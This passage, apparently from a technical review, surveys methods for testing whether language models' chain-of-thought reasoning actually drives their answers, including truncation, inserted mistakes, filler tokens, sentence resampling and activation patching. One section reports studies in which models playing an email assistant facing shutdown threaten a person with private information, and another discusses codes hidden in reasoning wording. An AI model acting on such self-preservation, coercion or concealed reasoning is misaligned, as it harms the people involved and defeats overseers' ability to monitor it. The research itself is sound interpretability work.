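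Even when the answer is available early in the reasoning, the model may not take its final answer from that point. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on school arithmetic. It finds that the correct answer is available after the first step in fewer than 5% of the runs that end correctly, and becomes available gradually as the calculation proceeds. But when the same models receive a finished chain, they tend to take the answer from wherever the text states it. The model can therefore calculate a number early and later copy it from a restatement near the end.

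A curve of forced answers also doesn't identify the sentence that mattered most. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compares the distribution of 100 forced answers before and after each sentence, and finds the largest shifts at calculations. But an earlier sentence, such as one that states the method, may already have determined the calculation.

Later text may also check an answer, and a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged. For example, the answer forced at the halfway point might look settled in 100 traces, with the second half then overturning it in ten and confirming it in ninety. In hindsight, the second halves of those ninety would seem redundant, but at the halfway point there was no way to tell which traces they would be.

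Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, forced an answer every 2,048 tokens in reasoning traces from Qwen3.5-9B and found the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the reasoning came after that point, and on a more varied set, 64% did. Stopping there would by definition change no answers, but finding the point requires the rest of the trace. When Lorup instead stopped as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the varied set, because the model would later have revised many answers that looked settled.

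Hidden states give a better signal than agreement, though stopping early still reduces accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize the final answer and stopped gpt-oss-20b when the probe gave a positive signal. On MATH-500, this saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full-trace accuracy. Waiting for five positive signals in a row kept 98% of the accuracy but saved only 26% of the tokens. They warn that later text may have uses that a forced answer can't reveal, such as helping the model judge its own confidence or respond to a follow-up question.

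Much of the later text can still be cut. Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct traces. The retrained model used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, with almost the same accuracy (82.0% against 82.2%). On the hard and varied sets, 86% of the reasoning it dropped had come after the answer was fixed. But it did worse on long problems. When Lorup let unfinished traces run to 80,000 tokens, the retrained model solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, and 15 of those 25 were in competition mathematics.

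## What does altering the reasoning text show?

Editing a reasoning trace can show what one early step contributes while the rest stays in place, and it can give the model false information. Cutting the trace short can't do either, because it only removes everything after the cut. An experimenter can put a wrong number into a trace, reword its first half, replace all of it with dots, delete one step, or paste in a step from a trace about a different problem.

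| Edit | What happens to the rest of the trace | Expected result if the answer depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake | The model usually rewrites it; some experimenters cut it | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | The model rewrites it | Accuracy holds if only the meaning matters, and falls if the exact wording matters |
| Replace the chain with filler | Nothing remains | Accuracy falls to its level without a chain |
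| Delete a step | It stays | The answer becomes less probable |
| Borrow a step from another trace | It stays | Accuracy falls |

How the experimenter treats the text after the edit, shown in the middle column, affects what a result means. Suppose an experimenter changes 120 to 100 in the second line of the chain for 5! and keeps the third line, which gives 120 as the final answer. The model can then copy 120 from the third line, whether or not it used the second. If the model has to rewrite the third line, it may repeat the 100 or correct the error. If the experimenter cuts the third line, the model has to answer from a chain that gives only the wrong product.

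### Mistakes, paraphrases and filler in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran the first three edits on the same chat model and question sets as their truncation test. To insert a mistake, they had a second model write a wrong version of one sentence, which produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. The chat model then continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two and reached the right answer, 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The right answer was slightly nearer to 6%.)

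They scored this test by the area over the curve, as they did for truncation. The area ranged from 0.07 on ARC Easy to 0.52 on AQuA. It was larger than under truncation on all eight tasks, and the order of the tasks was almost the same. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model sampled the rest of each chain at random, and a resampled chain can end in a different answer even without a mistake in it.

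Lanham and colleagues used the paraphrase test to look for information hidden in the wording, such as a code in the punctuation that helps the model but means nothing to a reader. The chat model reworded the first few sentences of a chain without seeing the question, then wrote the rest with the question visible. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks. They didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentence usually states the answer and a reworded version would still state it. The result is evidence against codes that rewording destroys, but weaker evidence against information carried by the choice of facts, which a good paraphrase preserves.

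Filler text can also test whether the model benefits from extra tokens regardless of their content. Each additional token gives the network another position at which to compute, so a model could do useful work there that doesn't appear in its text. Lanham and colleagues replaced each chain with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. Accuracy never rose, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA.

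### Filler helps some later models

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) also reported that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, but warned against assuming the same of larger models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that filler does help some newer models. He made models answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, with or without filler in the prompt. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Dots, lorem ipsum and repeats of the problem worked about as well.

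The effect of filler text varies between models. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, left GPT-3.5's at 6.7%, and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy to 68.3%, so its loss with filler probably came from the odd text rather than the extra length.

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write out its reasoning, so filler closed only about an eighth of the gap. But the gain means that replacing a chain with a long string of filler does more than remove the reasoning, since a model may compute while reading the filler. Zaman and Srivastava use filler only to test removal, scoring 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. They insert a single "..." because non-repeating filler had given more reliable measurements. This gives the model little extra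 room to compute, so the test is close to early answering with an empty chain.

### Models that repair the mistake

If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its reasoning chain, it may not have used the chain, or it may have corrected the mistake. GPT-4 often corrected the mistakes in the swapped chains in Paul and colleagues' experiment.

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how often models recover from edits to their reasoning. They took correct traces from nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters and edited each trace at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. The edits included a faulty step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a burst of random characters. They discarded the text after each edit and had the model continue from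 there eight times. In most cases, the models answered nearly every problem correctly in at least five of the eight attempts. Larger models recovered more often, and early edits did more damage than late ones.

These models' behavior after the edits suggests that they do use their chains, although the reasoning behind the 2023 test would imply that they make little use of them. They wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and irrelevant or false insertions could make the chain more than 200% longer. A model that took nothing from its chain would probably not react this way, and a test that records only the final answer misses the reaction.

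The recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on harder problems, because von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all nine models had solved. Some errors are also easier to repair than others. A model can restore a number miscopied from the previous line with almost no work, but it may have to redo a long calculation to correct its result. A fair test of dependence would therefore insert errors into results that take a lot of work to recompute.

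Newer models are also better at finding mistakes. On a benchmark where models must locate the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, GPT-4 succeeded on 44% of multi-step arithmetic problems and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 on 91%. If inserted mistakes change fewer answers in newer models, part of the reason may be that these models catch more of the mistakes, so the result alone would not show that they depend less on what they write.

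When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased everything up to the chosen point, accuracy fell and the traces became shorter. They had compared 100 of the paraphrased chains with the originals by hand to check that the meaning survived. The answer therefore depended on the style of the text as well as its content. The paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt. For example, one trace that began "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" was changed to begin "To solve this problem, I need to find". The models then used fewer such expressions and may have checked their work less. This explanation is simpler than information hidden in the wording, which is what the drop would have indicated under the 2023 test.

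### Measuring the loss of confidence

A mistake can weaken an answer without changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure this with normalized logit difference decay, or NLDD. A logit is the raw score a network gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They first compute the margin by which the right answer leads:

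LD = (highest logit of a correct token − highest logit of any other token) / S,

where S is the typical spread of that model's logits across its vocabulary. They then corrupt step k, cut everything after it, and compute

NLDD = 100 × (LD before − LD after) / |LD before|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that a wrong token now scores higher than the right one, and a negative value means that the corruption made the model more confident in the right answer. S is meant to make models comparable, but it is the same constant in both margins, so it cancels out of the second formula. Only the division by the original margin puts models on a common scale.

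Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task. In PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, they changed steps such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". In GSM8K, a set of math word problems, they changed the result of a calculation, for example from 30 eggs to 32. All three models answered at least 99% of the problems correctly when the reasoning text was unaltered.

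| Model | NLDD, PrOntoQA | Step with the highest NLDD (of 16) | NLDD, GSM8K | Step with the highest NLDD (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 16 | 96.7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 16 | 96.1 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −52.5 | 11 | 61.5 | 6 |

They call the step with the highest average NLDD the reasoning horizon. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and report that later steps have little effect on the answer or harm it. The evidence for a general horizon is weak. Every curve has a highest point, so finding one doesn't show that a horizon exists. For two of the models on PrOntoQA, the peak is the last step, so there are no later steps to test. Based on the step counts in the table, the peaks range from 63% to 100% of the way through the chain.

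Removing the steps after the false one creates a further problem. A low score for a late step may mean that the model makes little use of that step, or that the earlier steps, which remain intact, were already enough to produce the answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the step while keeping the ones that follow. The design also mixes the effect of the false step with the effect of losing the later ones. Separating the two would require a comparison in which the reasoning is cut at the same place without adding a false step.

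The strangest result is Gemma's on PrOntoQA, where corrupting the chain widened the right answer's lead by about half on average. Beyond step 11, the NLDD fell from −22.9 to −120.2. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed the answer in advance and that the written steps only interfered. They call this a causal disconnection between the chain and the answer, but a disconnected chain would give a score near zero. Changing the text changed the model's confidence substantially, so the chain did affect the answer, though in an unhelpful direction. The gain may also have come from cutting the later steps rather than from the false step.

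### A step borrowed from another trace

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, come closer to the replacement design that Ye and colleagues propose. They asked whether the steps a model writes after settling on an answer still affect that answer. To find such steps, they converted each layer's hidden states directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and tracked the probability of the right answer through the trace. They chose steps where this probability was high and barely changing.

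In each of 1,733 traces, they replaced the chosen step with text of the same length from a similar step in another trace. They kept everything else, including the later steps, and asked for a short answer. For comparison they did the same to a step one or two places away and to a randomly chosen step. (When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers around the commitment boundary, they kept different amounts of text in their two conditions.)

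Replacing the step written after commitment lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing the random one lowered it by 2.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the model does not use the text of the post-commitment steps to produce its answer.

The average hides large differences between tasks. On PrOntoQA, replacing the post-commitment step lowered accuracy by 0.088, perhaps because each deduction relies closely on the ones before it. On a task of tracking objects as people swap them, the same replacement raised accuracy by 0.097. The content of this step therefore affects accuracy on both tasks, even if the effects cancel out when results are pooled.

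Replacing a comparison step with a piece of another problem also caused only a small loss, two percentage points, probably because the rest of the trace remained, including later steps that the model had written with the original step in its context. The test therefore shows that the step was not needed once the trace was finished, but not that the model could have written the rest of the trace without it.

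### Deleting one unit at a time

The edits so far measure effects on the answer alone. AttriCoT, the method that Wei and colleagues introduce, also scores the effect of each step on every later step. It treats the question, the chain and the final answer as a single sequence of units, which are usually sentences or paragraphs, and works as follows:

1. Make one copy of the sequence for each unit, with that unit deleted and everything else in place.
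2. Run the model once on each copy without generating any text. Record the log-probability of each remaining unit of the model's output, averaged over its tokens.
3. For each output unit t, fit a linear model to these measurements: log-probability of t ≈ γ + Σ βⱼ zⱼ, summed over the earlier units j. Here zⱼ is 1 if unit j is present and 0 if it is missing, and γ is a constant.

The coefficient βⱼ is the importance of unit j for unit t. If deleting "1x2x3x4x5 = 120" lowers the average log-probability of "the final answer is 120" from −0.05 to −0.80, that line has an importance of 0.75 for the statement. When AttriCoT deletes only one unit at a time, the linear model fits perfectly and every coefficient is a difference of this kind. The fitting matters only in a version that also deletes pairs, which needs more computation and which Wei and colleagues found only slightly better.

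A linear model also cannot represent redundancy between steps. If either of two steps is enough to support the answer, deleting only one has little effect, so each scores near zero. Deleting both would show that they matter together, but the linear model can only divide that effect between them as if each contributed separately.

On five sets of problems, the method shows that a step's importance to later steps falls quickly over the next few steps and then levels off. The question matters most at the start, less as the chain develops, and somewhat more again in the middle or later part. Wei and colleagues think the model may be returning to the question to check an answer it has found.

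To compare AttriCoT with other methods, they had each method rank the units that come before a given output unit. They then deleted the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how far the log-probability of the output unit fell. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a method puts the influential units first. These are the areas for GSM8K, with four reasoning models of 8 to 14 billion parameters:

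| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Deletion scored by KL divergence | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Attention blocked in one layer (best version) | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |
| A language model ranks the units (best version) | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |

Attention blocking leaves the text in place but stops later tokens from attending to the chosen unit. AttriCoT's areas are 1.9 to 2.9 times as large as those for attention blocking. To save compute, however, Wei and colleagues blocked attention in only a single layer and skipped most of the layers after it, so the result is only weak evidence of how blocking a unit throughout the network would compare.

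The closest competitor to AttriCoT comes from *Thought Anchors*. In this comparison, it deletes units as AttriCoT does, but measures the shift in the whole next-token distribution. AttriCoT beat it by 3% to 19% on GSM8K, but the older method was slightly ahead for one model on a set of logic puzzles.

The scoring favors AttriCoT because it deletes units and measures the fall in log-probability, which is also how AttriCoT produces its ranking. No other method can do better on the first deletion, because AttriCoT has already tried deleting each unit on its own and ranks the most damaging one first. A method based on blocked attention measures the effect of a different intervention, and the score penalizes it wherever blocking and deletion give different results. AttriCoT is therefore good at predicting the effects of further deletions, but that doesn't make its ranking a better account of how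 the model used the complete trace.

### Text the model would not have written

All these edits can leave the model with text that it would hardly ever write itself. Researchers call such text off-policy, and text that the model could plausibly have written at that point on-policy. An off-policy edit may change the answer because the resulting text is strange, even if the answer didn't depend on the original text. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when long strings of dots lowered accuracy. Deletion can have the same effect if the next sentence refers to something that was removed.

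Some experiments begin with text the model didn't write. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) takes a correct reference chain of reasoning, alters it with arithmetic errors, wrong units, or skipped or extra steps, and has the model continue from the altered version. This measures how well a model handles flawed reasoning supplied by someone else, which may differ from how much it relies on reasoning it wrote itself.

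Ye and colleagues try to limit how unusual their edits are. They reject a corrupted step if its length changes by more than two tokens, or if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, exceeds 1.5 times the original value for GSM8K or 3.5 times for PrOntoQA. Because the PrOntoQA limit is looser, its false statements about wumpuses may still have been quite improbable under the models.

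Li and colleagues' text from other traces is much further from anything the model would write, but their comparison partly corrects for this because the nearby and random steps were also replaced with foreign text. The strangeness of the text alone therefore can't easily explain why replacing the targeted steps did more harm. It could still have contributed to the size of each effect, including the large ones on PrOntoQA and object tracking. Having the model write its own replacement would avoid most of this problem, but the model may write the same step again.

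## What does regenerating the reasoning from a chosen point show?

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step of a finished trace revealed little, because the model could still recover the answer from the other steps. Resampling also removes the later steps and has the model regenerate everything after a chosen point many times, so all the new text is the model's own.

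### A hundred rollouts with the sentence and a hundred without

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues set out the procedure in *Thought Anchors*. To score sentence i, they do the following:

1. Keep the trace up to and including sentence i, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Keep the trace only up to sentence i − 1 and do the same. The model now also writes its own replacement for sentence i.
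3. From the second set, drop every rollout whose replacement means much the same as the original sentence.
4. Compare the two sets of answers by KL divergence.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

importance(i) = KL( answers after a different replacement ‖ answers with sentence i kept ).

To illustrate the third step, suppose 90% of rollouts with the sentence give the right answer. In 100 rollouts without it, the model writes an equivalent sentence in 40, and 36 of those end correctly. It writes something different in the other 60, and only 24 of those end correctly. The sentence's importance is 0.75 if we count only the 60 rollouts where the model wrote something different, and 0.31 if we count all 100.

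Bogdan and colleagues use a small network to convert the original sentence and its replacement into vectors, and measure how similar their meanings are by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They set the cutoff at 0.8, the median over all their pairs, so about half of all replacements count as different.

They applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, using 20 competition mathematics traces, half of which ended correctly. The traces averaged about 144 sentences. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the initial zero doesn't count. From sentence 6 to sentence 12, fewer and fewer rollouts reach the correct answer, 19. The share then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes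 calculating the number's decimal value. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the change, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

The phrasing of a replacement for sentence 13 could change the final answer. "Let me think about the conversion process" led to a wrong answer, and "Let me try converting the number to decimal first" led to the right one. The second is so close to the original sentence that it provides little evidence of what would happen without the idea, so the method needs to filter out such replacements.

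A language model sorted all the sentences into eight kinds. Sentences that make a plan, and sentences that express doubt or go back on an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, although calculations made up a third of the text. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the same pattern. (The paper's other two methods, one of which blocks attention to a sentence, also pointed to plans and doubts.)

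Forced answers had shifted most at calculations. This is compatible with the resampling result, because a plan can determine which calculation the model makes, and resampling then attributes the effect to the plan. A low score for a calculation means the model would probably have reached the same result anyway, but the answer may still depend on the calculated number.

Noise probably doesn't explain the pattern. Chance differences between two samples push the estimated divergence above zero, especially when a sample is small. With two possible answers and no real effect, a simple estimate averages about 0.01 when both sets have 100 rollouts and 0.055 when one has only ten. Calculations have fewer replacements with a different meaning, so noise should have raised their scores more than those of plans.

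The same rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a sentence similar to a later one appears with and without the earlier one. In a problem about page numbers, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would later go through its steps again. Wei and colleagues say resampling cannot give scores between units of a trace, but this analysis does. They are right that resampling is less local, because the scores measure whether something similar appears in new traces.

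### The cost of one trace

Resampling requires generating far more text than truncation does. The rollouts that keep sentence i also serve as those that remove sentence i + 1, so each sentence needs only 100 new ones, but 144 sentences still require 14,400 rollouts. If a sentence averages 20 tokens and the regenerated text is about as long as the original, a rollout averages roughly 1,450 tokens, because those that start later are shorter, and the total is about 21 million tokens.

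Forcing one ten-token answer after each sentence takes 1,440 tokens, about 1/14,500 as many as resampling. Forcing 100 answers per sentence would take 144,000. These figures leave out the computation needed to read the existing text, which a program can largely share between runs. The number of tokens needed for resampling also grows with the square of the trace's length, so at the same rate a trace of 1,000 sentences would need about a billion.

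Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation the method's main limitation and think it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. They also tried a design that needs less computation. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate and generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé. They then resampled only once from each sentence and pooled sentences with similar meanings into 32 groups per résumé. For one résumé, stating that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of favorable decisions by 7.5 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Since these results are averages over a kind of sentence, they can't show what mattered in a particular trace.

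### When the model writes the idea again

Models often restate a removed idea later in the trace, so replacing a sentence once isn't enough to keep its content out. The answer can then look independent of a plan that the model still followed.

Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience by removing it, letting the model continue, and finding the new sentence closest to it in meaning. If the two are similar enough, they cut the new trace at that sentence and let the model continue from there. Resilience is the number of rounds for which the idea keeps reappearing. They also compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears from that point on.

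Their main tests use invented workplace scenarios. A model acts as an email assistant at a company, learns that it is about to be shut down and replaced, and comes across private information about the person responsible. They measured whether the model used the information as a threat. They took 20 traces from each of four open reasoning models, all ending in a threat, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

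Ordinary counterfactual importance was about equal for every kind of sentence. Under the stricter score, sentences that form a plan scored higher than the others, and statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after one to four rounds of regeneration. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that the statements are mostly rationalizations of a decision that has other causes. They call it a null finding and accept that a motive could operate inside the network without depending on these sentences.

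The high score for plans is harder to interpret because planning to send a threatening email is very close to sending one. If the strict score counts only rollouts in which no such plan appears, few of them will end in a threat, regardless of how much the original sentence contributed. This selection can also favor rollouts in which the model chose a different action for some unrelated reason.

Both scores also depend on the similarity cutoff. Macar and colleagues again use the median as the cutoff, but they compare sentences with a different network from the one in *Thought Anchors*, so a pair that counts as different in one paper might count as the same in the other. Cosine similarity can also miss differences that matter in an argument. "The total is 19" and "The total is 20" may score as near-duplicates, even when the solution depends on which is right.

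### Inserting sentences the model could have written

Resampling can add an idea to a trace as well as remove one. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage a model from making threats in one scenario and disclosing private information in another by inserting sentences that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the insertion point and used those with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces by the same model or a different one.

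Off-policy insertions barely changed how often the model threatened or disclosed. On-policy insertions had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. Macar and colleagues also checked whether the text just after each insertion took any notice of it:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, threat scenario | Ignored, disclosure scenario | Ignored, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
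| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Another trace by the same model | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In mathematics the order reverses, and the model ignored its own resampled sentences most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so a correction from another source works as well as the model's own. But resampled sentences still had the largest average effect on nearby text in mathematics (3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.49 for handwritten ones).

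The question and the text so far determine the model's hidden states, so a given sentence at a given point has the same effect whether the model wrote it or someone pasted it in. The advantage of on-policy text must therefore come from which sentences the methods supply and where they supply them. A resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, while a stock expression of doubt may not refer to anything specific. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent construct insertions while looking at the model's token probabilities, but these still worked less well than resampled ones. Sampling can also produce a sentence of doubt only where the model has some tendency to doubt, so on-policy insertions may occur more often at points where the model was already uncertain.

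This means the older editing experiments can also underestimate how much the answer depends on the trace, because the model may ignore inserted off-policy text.

### The advantage of a step

KL divergence shows how far the answers moved but not which way. It also rises when probability shifts between two wrong answers and the right one stays where it was. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid both problems with a measure from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. The value V(s) of a partial trace s is the probability that a rollout from it reaches a chosen outcome. The advantage of the next step a is the change it makes:

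A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

The outcome measured can be either the correct answer or the original trace's answer. Du and colleagues call the result self-advantage in the second case. In one geometry trace, the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer is the same before and after a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup. The chance rises from about 52% to 94% after a later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A.

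Advantage uses no similarity filter, so it includes the cases in which the model writes the same step again. If the model would write step a with probability π, the advantage relates to the effect of writing a rather than some other step by

effect compared with other steps = A(s, a) / (1 − π).

Suppose the answer is 90% likely after the step and 40% likely after any other, and the model writes the step 80% of the time. Then V(s) is 0.8 and the step's advantage is only 0.1, although replacing the step with a different one lowers the answer's probability by 0.5. Du and colleagues prove how the two quantities are related but don't measure the larger one, because they see no easy way to decide when two steps count as different.

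Noise is a serious problem at practical sample sizes. Du and colleagues run 50 rollouts from each point. They calculate that, in the worst case, the smallest difference they could reliably detect between two neighboring points is 0.28, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts per point. (By the same formula, 100 rollouts would detect about 0.20.) When they tested every step separately on half of the rollouts, only 10–36% of the steps that looked important also looked important on the other half.

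They therefore assume that the value stays level for a stretch and then jumps, which lets them pool all the rollouts on each side of a jump. They call a step consequential if its advantage is very probably above 0.1 or below −0.1. These labels held up on the other half of the rollouts 97–99% of the time. The assumption fails when the value rises gradually. In simulations of a steady rise over ten steps, the procedure still singled out a step in 67% of cases.

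Consequential steps are rare. In mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, they made up about 2% of steps, and about 0.5% when the model's longer thinking mode was on. In correct traces, expressions of doubt ranked high among these steps, as they did in *Thought Anchors*. But in thinking mode calculations did too, so the finding that calculations matter little may not hold for every model or measure.

### When the answer never varies

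A step can be essential and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a certain logical expression correctly. Every rollout from every point ends in the same answer, so every step scores zero, even those that calculate parts the answer needs. In the base-16 example, every rollout after the first 74 sentences was correct, so resampling can't show what the rest of that trace did. Resampling is likely to give little signal after the commitment boundary for the same reason, since Scalena and colleagues found that forced answers had settled by then. Macar and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B for the résumé task because its decisions varied.

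This limits one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of traces in which the correct answer was likely from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each rollout from the first step contains a full chain of thought, so a high success rate there shows only that the model will reliably solve the problem if it can write out its reasoning. It might fail if it had to answer at once.

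### Whether a reader can find the important steps

Du and colleagues also asked whether the text reveals which steps are consequential. They gave language models the question, the correct answer, the full trace and one step, and asked for the step's self-advantage. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance but remained far below the best score that the noise in the labels allows. They then trained four models specifically for the task, using labeled steps from other traces. The table shows how many of the steps that these trained readers ranked in their top 0.5% were in fact consequential:

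| Traces from Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode off | Consequential, same benchmarks as in training | Consequential, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in a wrong answer | 55–60% | 55–72% |
| Ended in the correct answer | 8–16% | 18–29% |

Because the labels are estimates, even a perfect reader would not reach 100%. Conservative estimates of the best possible score are 61–62% for wrong traces, and 72% and 56% for correct ones. The readers therefore did about as well as possible on their most confident picks in wrong traces, but poorly in correct ones.

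Without thinking mode, the model often produces a wrong answer abruptly at the end. Readers can do well on wrong traces by picking the step that states this answer, which may explain part of their success. The contrast between correct and wrong traces also depends on the outcome used to define advantage. When Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, the readers did worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones.

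Part of the difficulty is that advantage compares a step with everything the model might have written in its place, and none of those alternatives appear in the trace. A reader could understand the argument perfectly and still not know that the model would have reached the same step in 49 of 50 attempts.

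## What does replacing the model's internal activations show?

Cutting, editing or regenerating a trace changes both its words and the model's hidden states. Activation patching keeps the text fixed and replaces some of the hidden states with states recorded in another run.

### Copying a state from one run into another

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with two prompts. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that activation carried information that can determine the answer.

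For a chain of thought, the procedure could go like this:

1. Run the model on "5! equals what?" with a chain that gives the product as 120, and record the hidden states. The model answers 120.
2. Run it again with the same chain, except that the product is 100. The model answers 100.
3. Choose a position with the same role in both runs, here the product, and a layer, say layer 10.
4. Repeat the second run, but after layer 10 replace the hidden state at the product with the one from the first run. The higher layers then compute as usual.
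5. Score the new answer against the old one.

If the answer changes to 120, the model was still taking the number from that position above layer 10. If it stays at 100, attention may already have copied the number to the answer's position in a lower layer. A patch after the last layer cannot change the answer, even if the model used the product, because no other position reads the product's state after that point.

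### What counts as an effect

This example restores an answer that the second run had lost, which tests whether the copied state is sufficient to produce that answer in that setting. Copying in the other direction, from the 100 run into the 120 run, tests whether the patch breaks a right answer, and so whether the answer needed the state it replaces. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the chain states the product twice and the model can copy it from either place. Breaking one copy leaves the answer at 120, but restoring one copy in a run where both are wrong may be enough to bring 120 back.

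To score a patch, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference between the two candidate answers, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), scaled by the two unpatched runs:

effect = (LD patched − LD Colosseum run) / (LD Eiffel run − LD Colosseum run).

If the difference is −2 in the Colosseum run, 4 in the Eiffel run and 1 after the patch, the patch recovers 3 of the 6 points between the runs, so the effect is 0.5. Researchers have found that the plain probability of "Paris" can miss parts of the network that make the right answer less likely. One likely reason is that a probability near zero can't fall much further.

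A fall in the original answer's probability is weaker evidence than a change to an answer predicted in advance. Mehrafarin and colleagues divide the fall by the probability that remains, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.05 scores 17. The score is the same whether the lost probability went to the predicted answer or to nonsense, and damage almost anywhere in a network can lower the original answer's probability. Damage would rarely change an answer of 100 to a predicted answer of exactly 120. However, a test that counts only changes to the predicted answer misses partial effects.

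The results also depend on how the second run is made. Some researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the key words instead of swapping the words. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with swapped words. In another task, noise made an attention head look harmful, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never reaches on real text, and they recommend swapping in related words of the same length. This is hard to do with chains of thought, because a run with a chain is longer than a run without one.

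### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, compare a prompt that includes reasoning with one that doesn't. At each layer, they replace the hidden states at the reasoning's positions with states from the run without reasoning. They record D, the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, and count any rise as zero. As a control, they patch the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, and call the average fall over several draws (eight by default) the control drop, R. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) for that layer is

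CMI = max(0, D − R) / max(D + R, 0.001),

or zero if D + R is below 0.0001. These floors stop tiny fluctuations from producing large scores. If D is 0.6 and R is 0.2, the index is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they are 0.006 and 0.002, so the index shows how specific an effect is to the reasoning's positions, not how large it is.

They averaged the index over layers for the first 20 questions in their StrategyQA file:

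| Model | Mean CMI | Layers | Layers with an average above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 32 | 0–31 |
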